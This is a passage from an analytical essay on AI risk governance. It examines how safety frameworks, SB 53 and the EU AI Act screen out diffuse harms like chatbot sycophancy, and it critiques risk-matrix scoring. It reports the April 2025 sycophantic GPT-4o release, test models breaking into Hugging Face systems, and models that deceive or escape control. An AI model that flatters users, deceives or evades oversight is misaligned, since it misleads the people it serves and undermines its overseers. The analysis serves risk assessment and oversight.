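OpenAI released a notably sycophantic version of GPT-4o ten days after the new framework, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the removal of "mass manipulation" among the events leading up to the release. The old persuasion category probably would not have caught the problem, because it concerned changing what people believe or do, whereas sycophancy mostly confirms what they already think. The old Critical threshold was also far above anything a flattering chatbot does. The framework's tests also apply only to updates that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, which a change of personality would seldom do.

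### What "single incident" excludes

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a much lower numerical threshold. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains that large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers. In the definition reproduced by the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in "a single incident", to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to property losses above $1 billion.

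The incident must also involve particular kinds of conduct by the model, which do not include flattering a user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists helping to create or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight", and evading the developer's control.

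OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company complies with this law and with European rules. OpenAI published it in May 2026 as an addition to the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its own approach. The new document uses California's threshold, except that it counts only "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries.

For sycophancy, the "single incident" requirement matters more than the threshold of 50 deaths. Suppose that all 20,000 life-years lost in the worked example came from deaths, with 50 healthy years lost per death. The service would contribute to 400 deaths a year, eight times the legal threshold. But those deaths would follow from 400 separate conversations with different people. If each conversation counts as an incident, each incident has only one death, so even a threshold of two deaths would not be met.

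The acute incident in the same register would meet the numerical test if it killed 100 people at once. Its expected loss is 150 life-years a year, less than a hundredth of the loss from sycophancy. An assessor who used the single-incident rule to decide which risks to register, before scoring them, would include the acute incident and leave out sycophancy, the larger risk.

The same rule makes OpenAI's two documents hard to reconcile. A harm that killed 3,200 people a year, one at a time, could be severe under the Preparedness Framework but would fall below the single-incident threshold, which a cyberattack that killed 51 people would meet. OpenAI could still include the slower harm, because it presents the threshold as one example of a systemic risk, not the whole definition. But the categories it assesses are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control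 over a model.

A lawyer might argue that the release of a faulty model is a single incident, so all the resulting deaths count together. The company makes one decision on one day, and the update reaches every user within hours or days. The argument is reasonable for a sudden change like the GPT-4o update, but less so for a mild tendency that persists from one model to the next. In California it would probably fail anyway, because the law lists the conduct that counts.

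The legislature seems to have made these exclusions deliberately, because it wanted a law about catastrophes. Yet its findings, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The definition leaves out harms that reach a large scale without any large incident.

### The wider European definition

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", a term that fits diffuse harm better. *Article 3* defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and has a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. *Recital 110*, part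 of the explanatory text that accompanies the law, adds that systemic risks increase with "model reach", which is the main reason to worry about sycophancy.

A provider could still argue that sycophancy is not "specific" to high-impact capabilities, since cheaper and less capable models also flatter their users. It could also point to the weeks-long trials and say that nobody has shown a significant effect on public health. The first objection seems weaker for long personal conversations, where a more capable model is presumably better at sounding wise, but nobody has tested that objection in court or in a large experiment.

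The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the Act's broad terms into procedures. According to its *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the law, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models on the market. Sycophancy could come under the Code as harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. It could also come under the signatory's duty to look for further systemic risks, including risks to public health.

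Harmful manipulation is an awkward category for everyday sycophancy. OpenAI describes such manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. Everyday sycophancy can distort behaviour without anyone planning it, as a side effect of training a model to please people. A broad reading of "strategic" might cover a company that knowingly kept such a model because users came back more often, but OpenAI's examples don't support that reading.

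A framework may include a harm without rating it. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation and three other risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three and divides each into tiers of increasing capability, but it calls its work on harmful manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it. The company argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release, because an influence operation depends on what people do with a model.

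Sycophancy fits more naturally under public health, but it is covered only if the provider identifies the risk. OpenAI's document, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, has no public-health category. The legal definition is broad enough to include sycophancy, but a company can meet it with a list of risks that omits sycophancy.

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards want regulators to close gaps like this with broader assessments of systemic risk that explicitly include collective harms, because failures that look local can grow until they disrupt whole social systems. Their proposal would give assessors a reason to add up effects across users, but assessors would still have to find out how big those effects are.

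Other developers have made similar choices. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* describes the change but mistakenly attributes the framework to OpenAI. The addition covers severe harm from models with powerful manipulative abilities, so a mildly flattering assistant would not obviously qualify. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set its thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Anthropic does work on sycophancy outside that policy, and its researchers produced some of the best data on how often Claude distorts users' beliefs.

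### Why a company might want a narrow screen

OpenAI defends its high bar as a way to give the worst risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Safety teams have limited time, and a long list of familiar problems could leave them too little to work on preventing a rare catastrophe. An engineered pathogen, for example, might cause a pandemic that kills millions of people, which no software update could correct.

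Acting on an admitted risk takes time and computing power, which strengthens this argument. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. It was also dealing with an incident in which models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company had to take measures like these for every known flaw, it would either stop releasing models or stop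 taking its thresholds seriously.

A narrow screen is also easier to apply. OpenAI can describe a cyberattack that a model should not be able to carry out alone, then test whether it can. It is much harder to say how much agreeableness should block a release, particularly when people also benefit from supportive answers.

Supporters can add that companies can correct reversible harms after release, and that other teams and laws cover them in the meantime. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and ZwillGen notes that some states are considering separate bills on companion chatbots and mental-health treatment. On this view, leaving sycophancy out of a catastrophic-risk framework doesn't imply that it is unimportant, because the framework is meant for a different kind of harm.

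That comparison holds only if somebody else is responsible for the food. The British government, for example, keeps a separate list of chronic risks alongside its register of acute ones. If a company screens a harm out of its main framework and no other process can delay a release, nobody is effectively responsible for that harm. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how this can happen.

### The GPT-4o update

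OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory may also have increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

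Before the release, the company ran its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaved and "felt" in use | Some testers were uneasy, mainly about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
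| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. It can show which version people prefer, but not whether they are better off with it. OpenAI had therefore used approval both to train the model and to check it.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's researchers were working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users. But none of this work was part of the release process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy. The tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. Tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception and made-up facts, were used more to track progress. OpenAI also says it had not made personal advice a primary focus,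 because far fewer people had used ChatGPT that way a year earlier.

The company then had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Its governance framework describes a general practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company can't exclude the possibility, even without direct evidence. By contrast, doubt was not enough to delay GPT-4o over sycophancy in April 2025. Some experts had noticed that something was off, but the company went ahead because its numbers looked good. Admission to a framework can therefore change who has to prove what, since doubt about a tracked capability can be enough to delay a model.

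The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the sycophantic version for roughly five days.

This is good evidence that a company can act fast after release, and it partly supports the argument for a narrow screen. But the update was unusually easy to notice because the change was large and abrupt. There is no such change to notice in a model that has always flattered its users a little, or in one that drifts slowly over many updates. Restoring the old version also could not help people who had already acted on bad advice, and it did not remove ordinary sycophancy. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested between March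 and August 2025 endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' judgements even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These commitments directly address what went wrong in April. But the promise set no threshold for how much sycophancy would stop a launch, whereas the Preparedness Framework describes in advance the capabilities that require action.

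OpenAI has since given the problem more attention. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among that model's advances. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In all three areas, a larger share of Astra's messages complied with company policy than of the previous model's. Like OpenAI's earlier mental-health tests, these use deliberately hard cases, so they can show whether a new model is safer than the old one but not how often it fails in normal use.

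### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which largely dated from 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release, and to reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

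OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse.

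The August announcement mentioned neither sycophancy nor persuasion. It covered models that escape their test environments, attack computer systems or behave deceptively, and a revision that addresses these could leave the five criteria unchanged. A change to the rules on sycophancy is more likely to come through the Model Spec, which OpenAI updated on 29 October 2026. Until OpenAI publishes new criteria, it still uses the April 2025 ones to decide which capabilities to track. An assessor who wants sycophancy on the list will have to show either that its harm is immediate or that it cannot be remedied.

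## Choosing what counts as one event

If a company does add sycophancy to its risk register, the assessor has to choose the entry's unit of assessment, which is what the entry counts as one event. It could be one bad answer, one user's conversations over a year, or the whole service over a year. This choice can change sycophancy's rating from green to red, though it hardly matters for explosions, which are clearly separate events.

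### Events and conditions

Like the UK Ministry of Defence, the US Department of Defense separates hazards from accidents, which it calls mishaps in its standard for military contractors, *MIL-STD-882C System Safety Program Requirements* (1993). Contractors judge a hazard's severity by the worst credible mishap it could cause. In these terms, a worn seal is a hazard that can cause a mishap such as a fuel spill. Sycophancy is also a hazard, and its mishaps are users' bad decisions.

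AI risk managers have inherited this way of thinking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists matrices among the common ways to combine severity and likelihood. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a risk register for AI agents in which each entry must involve a failure: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. One of its examples is an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. Each query is trivial, but an overwhelmed database is a recognisable event. A chatbot's flattery may never produce a comparable event for its users. The model may not even be failing in the ordinary sense if its developer trained it on answers that users liked.

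Some scoring methods also give slow harms fewer points. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines risk as the potential for an "event" to lead to an undesired outcome. Its formula includes speed of onset, so a gradual hazard scores lower than an otherwise identical sudden one. But it also includes duration and detectability, and sycophancy could gain points on both because it persists and is hard to notice.

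Asking for events is useful because a team can count them, investigate them and check whether a safeguard has made them rarer. Safety engineers also have a procedure for harmful conditions. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines a health hazard as a condition, such as noise, vibration or a toxic material, that can cause acute or chronic illness through exposure. The contractor has to measure or estimate the exposure and should consider the total effect of everything acting on the operator. An assessor of sycophancy needs much the same information. But the contractor then rates the health hazard with the same severity and likelihood tables used for accidents, and so still has to decide what to count.

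### Three ratings of the same service

The table shows three ways of rating the invented chatbot service, using the same figures as before. The service gives 100 million harmful answers a year, and the user loses an average of 0.0002 healthy life-years from each one.

| Unit of assessment | Likelihood within a year | Loss in healthy life-years | Likelihood × severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
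| One conversation | Practically certain to happen somewhere | 0.0002 | 5 × 1 | 5 green |
| One user's year | 64% for any given user | About 0.0003 | 5 × 1 | 5 green |
| One year of the whole service | Practically certain | 20,000 | 5 × 5 | 25 red |

The 64% is the chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that a user gets at least one harmful answer in 50 conversations, if each has a 2% chance of producing one. Users who get at least one lose slightly more than 0.0002 life-years on average, because some get two or more. Both figures are far below 0.01 life-years, where the second severity band begins.

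Sycophancy ranked below the acute incident in the original register because the team compared the loss from one conversation with the incident's loss across the whole service. Suppose the incident would kill 100 users who each had 50 healthy years left. If the team rates both risks for a single user, that user's chance of dying in the incident is 3 in 100 million a year, so the incident scores 1 × 3 = 3 and sycophancy scores 5. If the team rates both for the whole service, the incident scores 12 and sycophancy 25. Sycophancy ranks higher both times, which matches the expected losses, although both risks are green when rated for a single user.

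But rating a year of the whole service can exaggerate a harm. The loss is practically certain, so it gets the top likelihood rank, and any certain loss above one life-year scores at least 15, which is red. If the same model had only 10,000 users, they would lose a total of 2 life-years a year, and the harm would still be rated red. If each harmful answer took away 47 seconds of healthy life, the two risks would have equal expected losses, but sycophancy would score 20 and the incident 12. A score of 25 is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy deserves priority. The expected loss of 20,000 life-years is better evidence, if the inputs are right.

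### The ceiling on the likelihood axis

The likelihood axis in the example shows the chance that an event happens at least once in a year. If events happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, that chance is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718.

| Average number of events per year | Chance of at least one | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 |
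| 100 million | Practically 100% | 5 |

For rare events, the chance and the average number are almost the same, so multiplying the chance by the loss gives a good estimate of the expected loss. The likelihood axis therefore works well for the accidents that matrices usually cover. Above about one event a year, the average number can keep rising but the chance can't exceed 100%, so the last three rows of the table all get rank 5.

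Real matrices have the same ceiling. In an example grid from the 1993 military standard, the top band contains everything above a probability of 1 in 10. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used similar bands for infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Three viruses, with frequencies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, all fell into the top band. Grouping them together mattered little because the frequencies were proportions, which cannot exceed 1, so the top band covered at most a tenfold range. If a matrix instead uses a yearly count of harmful answers, its top band has no upper limit.

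Some organisations put counts on the likelihood axis, which raises the upper limit but doesn't remove it. A draft airport matrix on the website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a top band for events likely to happen once a day or several times a week. The *Risk Log Score Matrix* from BVES, an electric utility, has a top band for more than 10 events a year and calculates that band's scores as if there were about 32. That may be reasonable for faults on a power network. If the chatbot company used the same band for its 100 million harmful answers, it would understate their number by a factor of about 3 million.

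### A small leak and a large spill

Krisper shows what the ceiling can do with an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One piece of equipment spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. Another spills ten pounds once a week. The weekly total for the small leak is

1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds.

That is more than five times the ten pounds from the large spill. Under the 1993 standard, both kinds of spill would probably count as "frequent", the highest likelihood level. A one-ounce spill is "negligible" in severity, which gives a rating of MEDIUM. A ten-pound spill is "marginal" or even "critical", and either gives HIGH. The smaller risk therefore gets the higher rating, which is called a rank reversal.

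The small leak happens 840 times as often as the large spill and loses 1/160 as much fuel each time. The severity axis reflects the difference in size, but the top likelihood level doesn't show the larger difference in frequency.

The rating affects who decides whether to accept a risk. In the standard's example scheme, a service acquisition executive decides for a HIGH risk, while a less senior program executive officer can accept a MEDIUM one. Under another example grid in the same standard, the ten-pound spill is "unacceptable" and the ounce leak is "acceptable with review". A third grid gives each of its 20 cells a different number, with 1 as the worst. The ounce leak gets 13, and the ten-pound spill gets 7 or 3. A finer scale does not help if the team still rates one spill at a time.

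Counting a week of leaking as one event solves the problem. Both events then happen once a week, but the ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds and the other event loses 10, so the ounce leak can't get the lower severity. This assumes that a pound of fuel does the same damage whether it escapes slowly or all at once.

### One item and the whole fleet

The military standards give assessors a way to think about scale by defining each likelihood level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet.

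| Level | One item | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously |
| Probable | Will happen several times in the item's life | Will happen often |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some time in the item's life | Will happen several times |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected |
| Improbable | So unlikely that people can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible |

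The 2012 edition keeps both columns. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version of that edition, from September 2023, as current. A US Army table, *Mishap Risk Management Process Probability Categories*, also gives separate definitions for one soldier and for all soldiers exposed to the hazard. A chatbot company could write separate definitions for one user and for all users.

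The two columns prevent a common misunderstanding, because the same description can correspond to a different level in each. An event that "will happen several times" is Probable for one vehicle but only Occasional for a fleet. NIFC's *Risk Assessment Matrix*, from the US fire services, rates an event that is "Unlikely to occur, but possible" as Remote for an individual and Improbable for a fleet. If an assessor doesn't say which column applies, readers can't be sure of the level.

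The columns also show that a harm can be very unlikely for one person and still happen regularly across a population. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 2 million chance of contributing to any given user's death in a year. That is Improbable for the user under the 2012 edition's numerical example, where the level covers anything below 1 in a million. But with 100 million users, the company should expect 50 deaths a year, so the fleet definition in the same row, "unlikely but possible", doesn't fit. The Department of Defense anticipated this problem and says that contractors should define the size of the fleet and may have to change the definitions to suit it.

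Fleet likelihood would therefore help an assessor notice grave harms to a few users, such as a death after a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but not small harms to many users. Everyday sycophancy is already at the top likelihood level, and the assessor would still rate its severity by a single mishap. The ounce leak would have the same problem, because no column gives the total amount leaked.

An appendix to the 2012 edition more usefully defines frequency as the number of mishaps during a specified exposure, such as the life of one item, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. An assessor who writes down both the number of mishaps and the exposure has to say what counts as a mishap. Leaving that vague can cause confusion even with good data.

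For example, a briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, rated rollovers of armoured vehicles as Occasional, meaning that they would happen several times across the fleet. The fleet of 20,000 vehicles had 751 rollovers in just under five years, or about three a week. "Several times" better describes the 21 rollovers in which Americans died. Dividing by the number of vehicles gives about 3.8% for all rollovers, which is Probable under the 2012 edition's numerical bands, and 0.1% for fatal ones, which is Occasional. The difference doesn't affect the rating if the severity is death, because both levels are High. If the worst result were a few lost days of work, the risk would be Serious at Probable and Medium at Occasional.

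### Splitting and merging lines

An assessor can also lower a rating by dividing one harm among several lines. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and warns that each part will appear to have a lower risk than the whole. The table divides the invented service's sycophancy into three harms, with invented figures that add up to the same total.

| Register line | Harmful answers per year | Average loss per answer, in life-years | Yearly loss, in life-years | Score per conversation | Score per year of service |
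|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | 80 million | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 5 green | 20 red |
| Dependence | 19 million | 0.0004 | 7,600 | 5 green | 20 red |
| Reinforced delusion | 1 million | 0.0044 | 4,400 | 5 green | 20 red |
| All sycophancy | 100 million | 0.0002 | 20,000 | 5 green | 25 red |

If the team rates one conversation at a time, all three lines are green, so the team has no reason to look further. Yet each line represents a loss at least 29 times the 150 life-years lost in the incident, which is rated amber. Splitting the harm into separate lines distorts the rating less if the team rates a year of service, because the scores only drop from 25 to 20.

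Splitting can also lower the rating of a rare event. The team could divide the acute incident, which has a 3% chance of happening each year, into 16 equally likely causes. Each cause would have a chance of just under 0.2%, so each line would score 1 × 4 = 4, which is green, even though the service would be as dangerous as before.

A matrix has no built-in way to combine the ratings of a harm that has been split into separate risks. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists this limitation: risks "cannot be aggregated", so no number of low risks equals a medium one. The Ministry of Defence also notes that matrices handle issues one at a time and don't help people understand overall exposure.

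*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes two summaries for AI assessments. One gives the highest risk level in the assessment, and the other counts the scenarios in each cell. Neither adds the risks together. For the three sycophancy lines, they would show a low maximum and three entries in one cell. The method also sorts scenarios by the kind of societal damage they could cause, such as "social fabric erosion" or "public health disintegration". This could at least help an assessor notice that several low-rated lines belong together.

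Splitting is often sensible because bad advice, dependence and reinforced delusion may have different causes, affect different users and need different safeguards. A merged line could also hide a grave harm to a few people behind a small average. In the table, the loss from a reinforced delusion is 44 times the loss from a piece of bad advice, but the average loss for all sycophancy is only twice that of bad advice. The team can keep the separate lines if it also adds a parent line with the total. It then has to remove any overlap, since a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot and follows its bad advice could appear in two lines.

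### How a unit can produce a wanted rating

A team that knows the grid can choose the colour it wants and then define the event to get that colour. The next table rates the invented service in six more or less defensible ways.

| What the team rates | Likelihood × severity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, using its own 2% chance of harm | 3 × 1 | 3 green |
| One second of the whole service | 5 × 1 | 5 green |
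| One minute of the whole service | 5 × 2 | 10 amber |
| One day of the whole service | 5 × 3 | 15 red |
| One year of the whole service | 5 × 5 | 25 red |
| Any harmful answer, with the death of one user as the severity | 5 × 3 | 15 red |

The service causes the loss of about 0.0006 life-years a second, 0.04 a minute and 55 a day, so a team can raise the severity from rank 1 to rank 3 by choosing a longer period. Two of the ratings also contain errors. The score of 3 uses a chance per conversation on an axis that shows chances per year. The last row pairs the likelihood of any harmful answer with the severity of the worst one, as if every harmful answer could be expected to kill someone. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that when one issue can have many outcomes, it is hard to know which likelihood and severity to pair.

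Teams often have a reason to prefer a low rating. The Ministry warns that experts who know the matrix may, knowingly or not, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from management. Krisper gives an example from car safety, where moving a borderline hazard from the strictest safety level to the next can halve the work of product development. Engineers there may measure exposure by how often a situation happens or by the share of operating time it takes up, and switching between the two can change the score completely. Teams can also have a reason to prefer a high rating. For instance, a safety team that wants a larger budget might rate severity by the death of a user.

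People can have honest reasons for choosing a different unit. An engineer comparing two models may want the harm per conversation, and a user deciding whether to rely on a chatbot may want the harm per person. A company uses its register to decide where to spend its safety budget, so the register should record the total harm across everyone the company serves.

### A rule for every line

Each register line should state what counts as one event, whose losses are included, and over what period. Every line should use the same population and period, even if the events differ. The table applies this rule to the two risks in the example.

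| | Sycophancy | Acute incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: one event | One harmful answer to a request for advice | One incident |
| Population | All 100 million users | All 100 million users |
| Period | One year | One year |
| Expected number of events | 100 million | 0.03 |
| Average loss per event, in life-years | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, in life-years | 20,000 | 150 |

The last row serves as a check, because the expected yearly loss across all users has to be 20,000 life-years whether a team describes sycophancy per answer, per user or per day. If it changes, the team has made a mistake or changed its assumptions about the harm. The figures also let a reader recalculate the rating with another unit, which is impossible if the line contains only "5 × 1, green".

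For a rare event, the team can use the loss from one occurrence on the severity axis. If it expects more than about one event a year, it should use the year's total loss, because additional events no longer raise the likelihood rating. The team should settle all this before anyone sees a score. If someone later changes the unit or splits a line, the register should show the rating before and after the change.

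## What bands and scores do to the rating

After a team chooses the unit and the period, it then turns each estimate into a rank and each pair of ranks into a score. Both steps discard information. Some of the resulting errors affect every line in a register, while others mainly affect harms like sycophancy. The invented chatbot service's grid can reproduce most of these errors.

### One cell, many sizes of risk

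The acute incident sits in the cell with likelihood rank 3 and severity rank 4. That cell covers risks with a yearly chance of 1–5% and a loss of 100–10,000 healthy life-years, so the expected yearly loss can be anywhere from 1 life-year (0.01 × 100) to 500 (0.05 × 10,000). Someone who sees only the score of 12 can't tell these apart. Risk analysts call it range compression when risks of very different sizes get the same rating.

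Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists range compression among the method's main defects. He estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Range compression also appears in real data. When Vatanpour and colleagues rated infections from donated blood, their "low" category held risks from 0.003 to 3 on their scale, a thousandfold range.

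A top band with no upper limit compresses all losses above its threshold into one score, however large they are. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examines a drilling matrix whose worst category starts at $20 million. On that matrix, the Macondo oil-well blowout, which cost BP about $50 billion, would get the same severity score as a $20 million loss.

Sycophancy has this problem if the team rates a year of the whole service. The table compares four projects the company could fund.

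| Project | Life-years saved per year | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut sycophancy's yearly burden by 40% | 8,000 | 25 red | 25 red |
| Cut sycophancy's yearly burden by 55% | 11,000 | 25 red | 20 red |
| Cut the incident's yearly chance from 3% to 0.9% | 105 | 12 amber | 8 amber |
| Cut the incident's yearly chance from 3% to 0.1% | 145 | 12 amber | 4 green |

The first project saves more than 50 times as much as preventing the incident altogether would, but it leaves the score at 25. A manager whose bosses judge progress by scores or colours has a reason to choose the last project.

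Rating one conversation at a time hides increases in harm. The average harmful answer causes a loss of 0.0002 life-years, and the lowest severity band extends to 0.01. The loss per answer could therefore grow almost fiftyfold, raising the yearly burden from 20,000 life-years to nearly a million, without changing the score of 5.

### Arithmetic on ranks

The scores also depend on multiplying ordinal ratings, which has no defined meaning. The distinction between ordinal and ratio scales goes back to Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Stevens also described nominal scales, which show only whether things are the same or different (Krisper's example is kinds of fruit), and interval scales, which show how much more but not how many times as much (Krisper's example is temperature).

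Any sound conclusion about lengths has to hold in both inches and centimetres, and the same principle underlies all four types. As the statistician David Hand explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens wanted researchers to use only those statistics that stay the same when they switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers. For a ratio scale, the legitimate switches are changes of unit, which keep proportions the same. On an ordinal scale, any numbers in the right order will do, so a team may label five bands 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 20, but products of the labels can change when the team switches from one set to the other.

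Krisper lists several numberings that organisations use. The next table applies some of them to the original register, in which the team rated sycophancy per conversation. The estimates and the bands stay the same.

| Numbering of the five bands, from least to most serious | Sycophancy | Incident | Which one ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Incident |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Incident |
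| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 4 × 8 = 32 | Incident |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (lowest product is worst) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Sycophancy |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 for likelihood; 1 to 5 for severity | 20 × 1 = 20 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Sycophancy |

Reversing the numbers, so that 1 is the worst, is enough to flip the order in which harms rank. Starting the scale at zero is also dangerous, because multiplying by a severity of zero gives a harm in the lowest severity band a score of zero however often it happens.

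Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply Stevens's rules ignore both old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. A practical risk manager might likewise say that it doesn't matter whether multiplying ranks is legitimate, as long as the products put risks in roughly the right order. That is a reasonable test, but the products sometimes fail it badly.

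### When the smaller risk scores higher

Suppose the chatbot company adds two more risks to its register. One has a 0.5% chance each year of losing 20,000 healthy life-years, so its expected loss is 100 and it scores 2 × 5 = 10. The other has a 2% chance of losing 150, so its expected loss is 3 and it scores 3 × 4 = 12. The second risk ranks higher although the first has 33 times the expected loss. The fuel-leak example showed the same kind of rank reversal, but here both risks are rare, so the ceiling on the likelihood axis does not cause it.

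This happens because a one-rank step can represent very different increases in loss or chance. Going from severity rank 4 to 5 raises a score by a quarter, while the loss in this example rises 133-fold. Going from likelihood rank 2 to 3 raises a score by half, although the chance rises only fourfold. The second risk therefore gets the higher score, even though its advantage in likelihood is much smaller than the first risk's advantage in severity.

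A reversal can also arise when one risk has several possible outcomes. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example in which a weather warning requires at least a 10% chance in a single severity category. Forecast A gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. Forecast B gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. Only B leads to a warning, although A carries a 27% chance of weather that is at least moderate. Taggart and Wilke avoid this by defining each category to include anything worse.

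The example grid has the same weakness. A fault with a 0.9% chance each of causing the loss of 50, 5,000 and 50,000 life-years gets three scores, the highest of which is 10. A fault with a 1.1% chance of causing the loss of 5,000 life-years gets 12, even though its expected loss is about 55 life-years and the first fault's is about 495. Sycophancy's possible outcomes are at least this spread out, since a flattering answer may do a user no harm, waste their evening or, in the worst case, lead to their death.

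These comparisons judge risks by expected loss, and some decision theorists would object. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a risk also depends on how much the person deciding wants to avoid each outcome, and that most people are not neutral between a small certain loss and a large unlikely one. But a stronger aversion to large losses would make the first reversal worse, because the risk with the lower score also has the larger possible loss. It could justify ranking the acute incident above sycophancy, but only if the company counted each life-year lost in the incident about 133 times as heavily as one lost to bad answers. Readers could not tell from the scores of 12 and 5 that the company had made such a choice.

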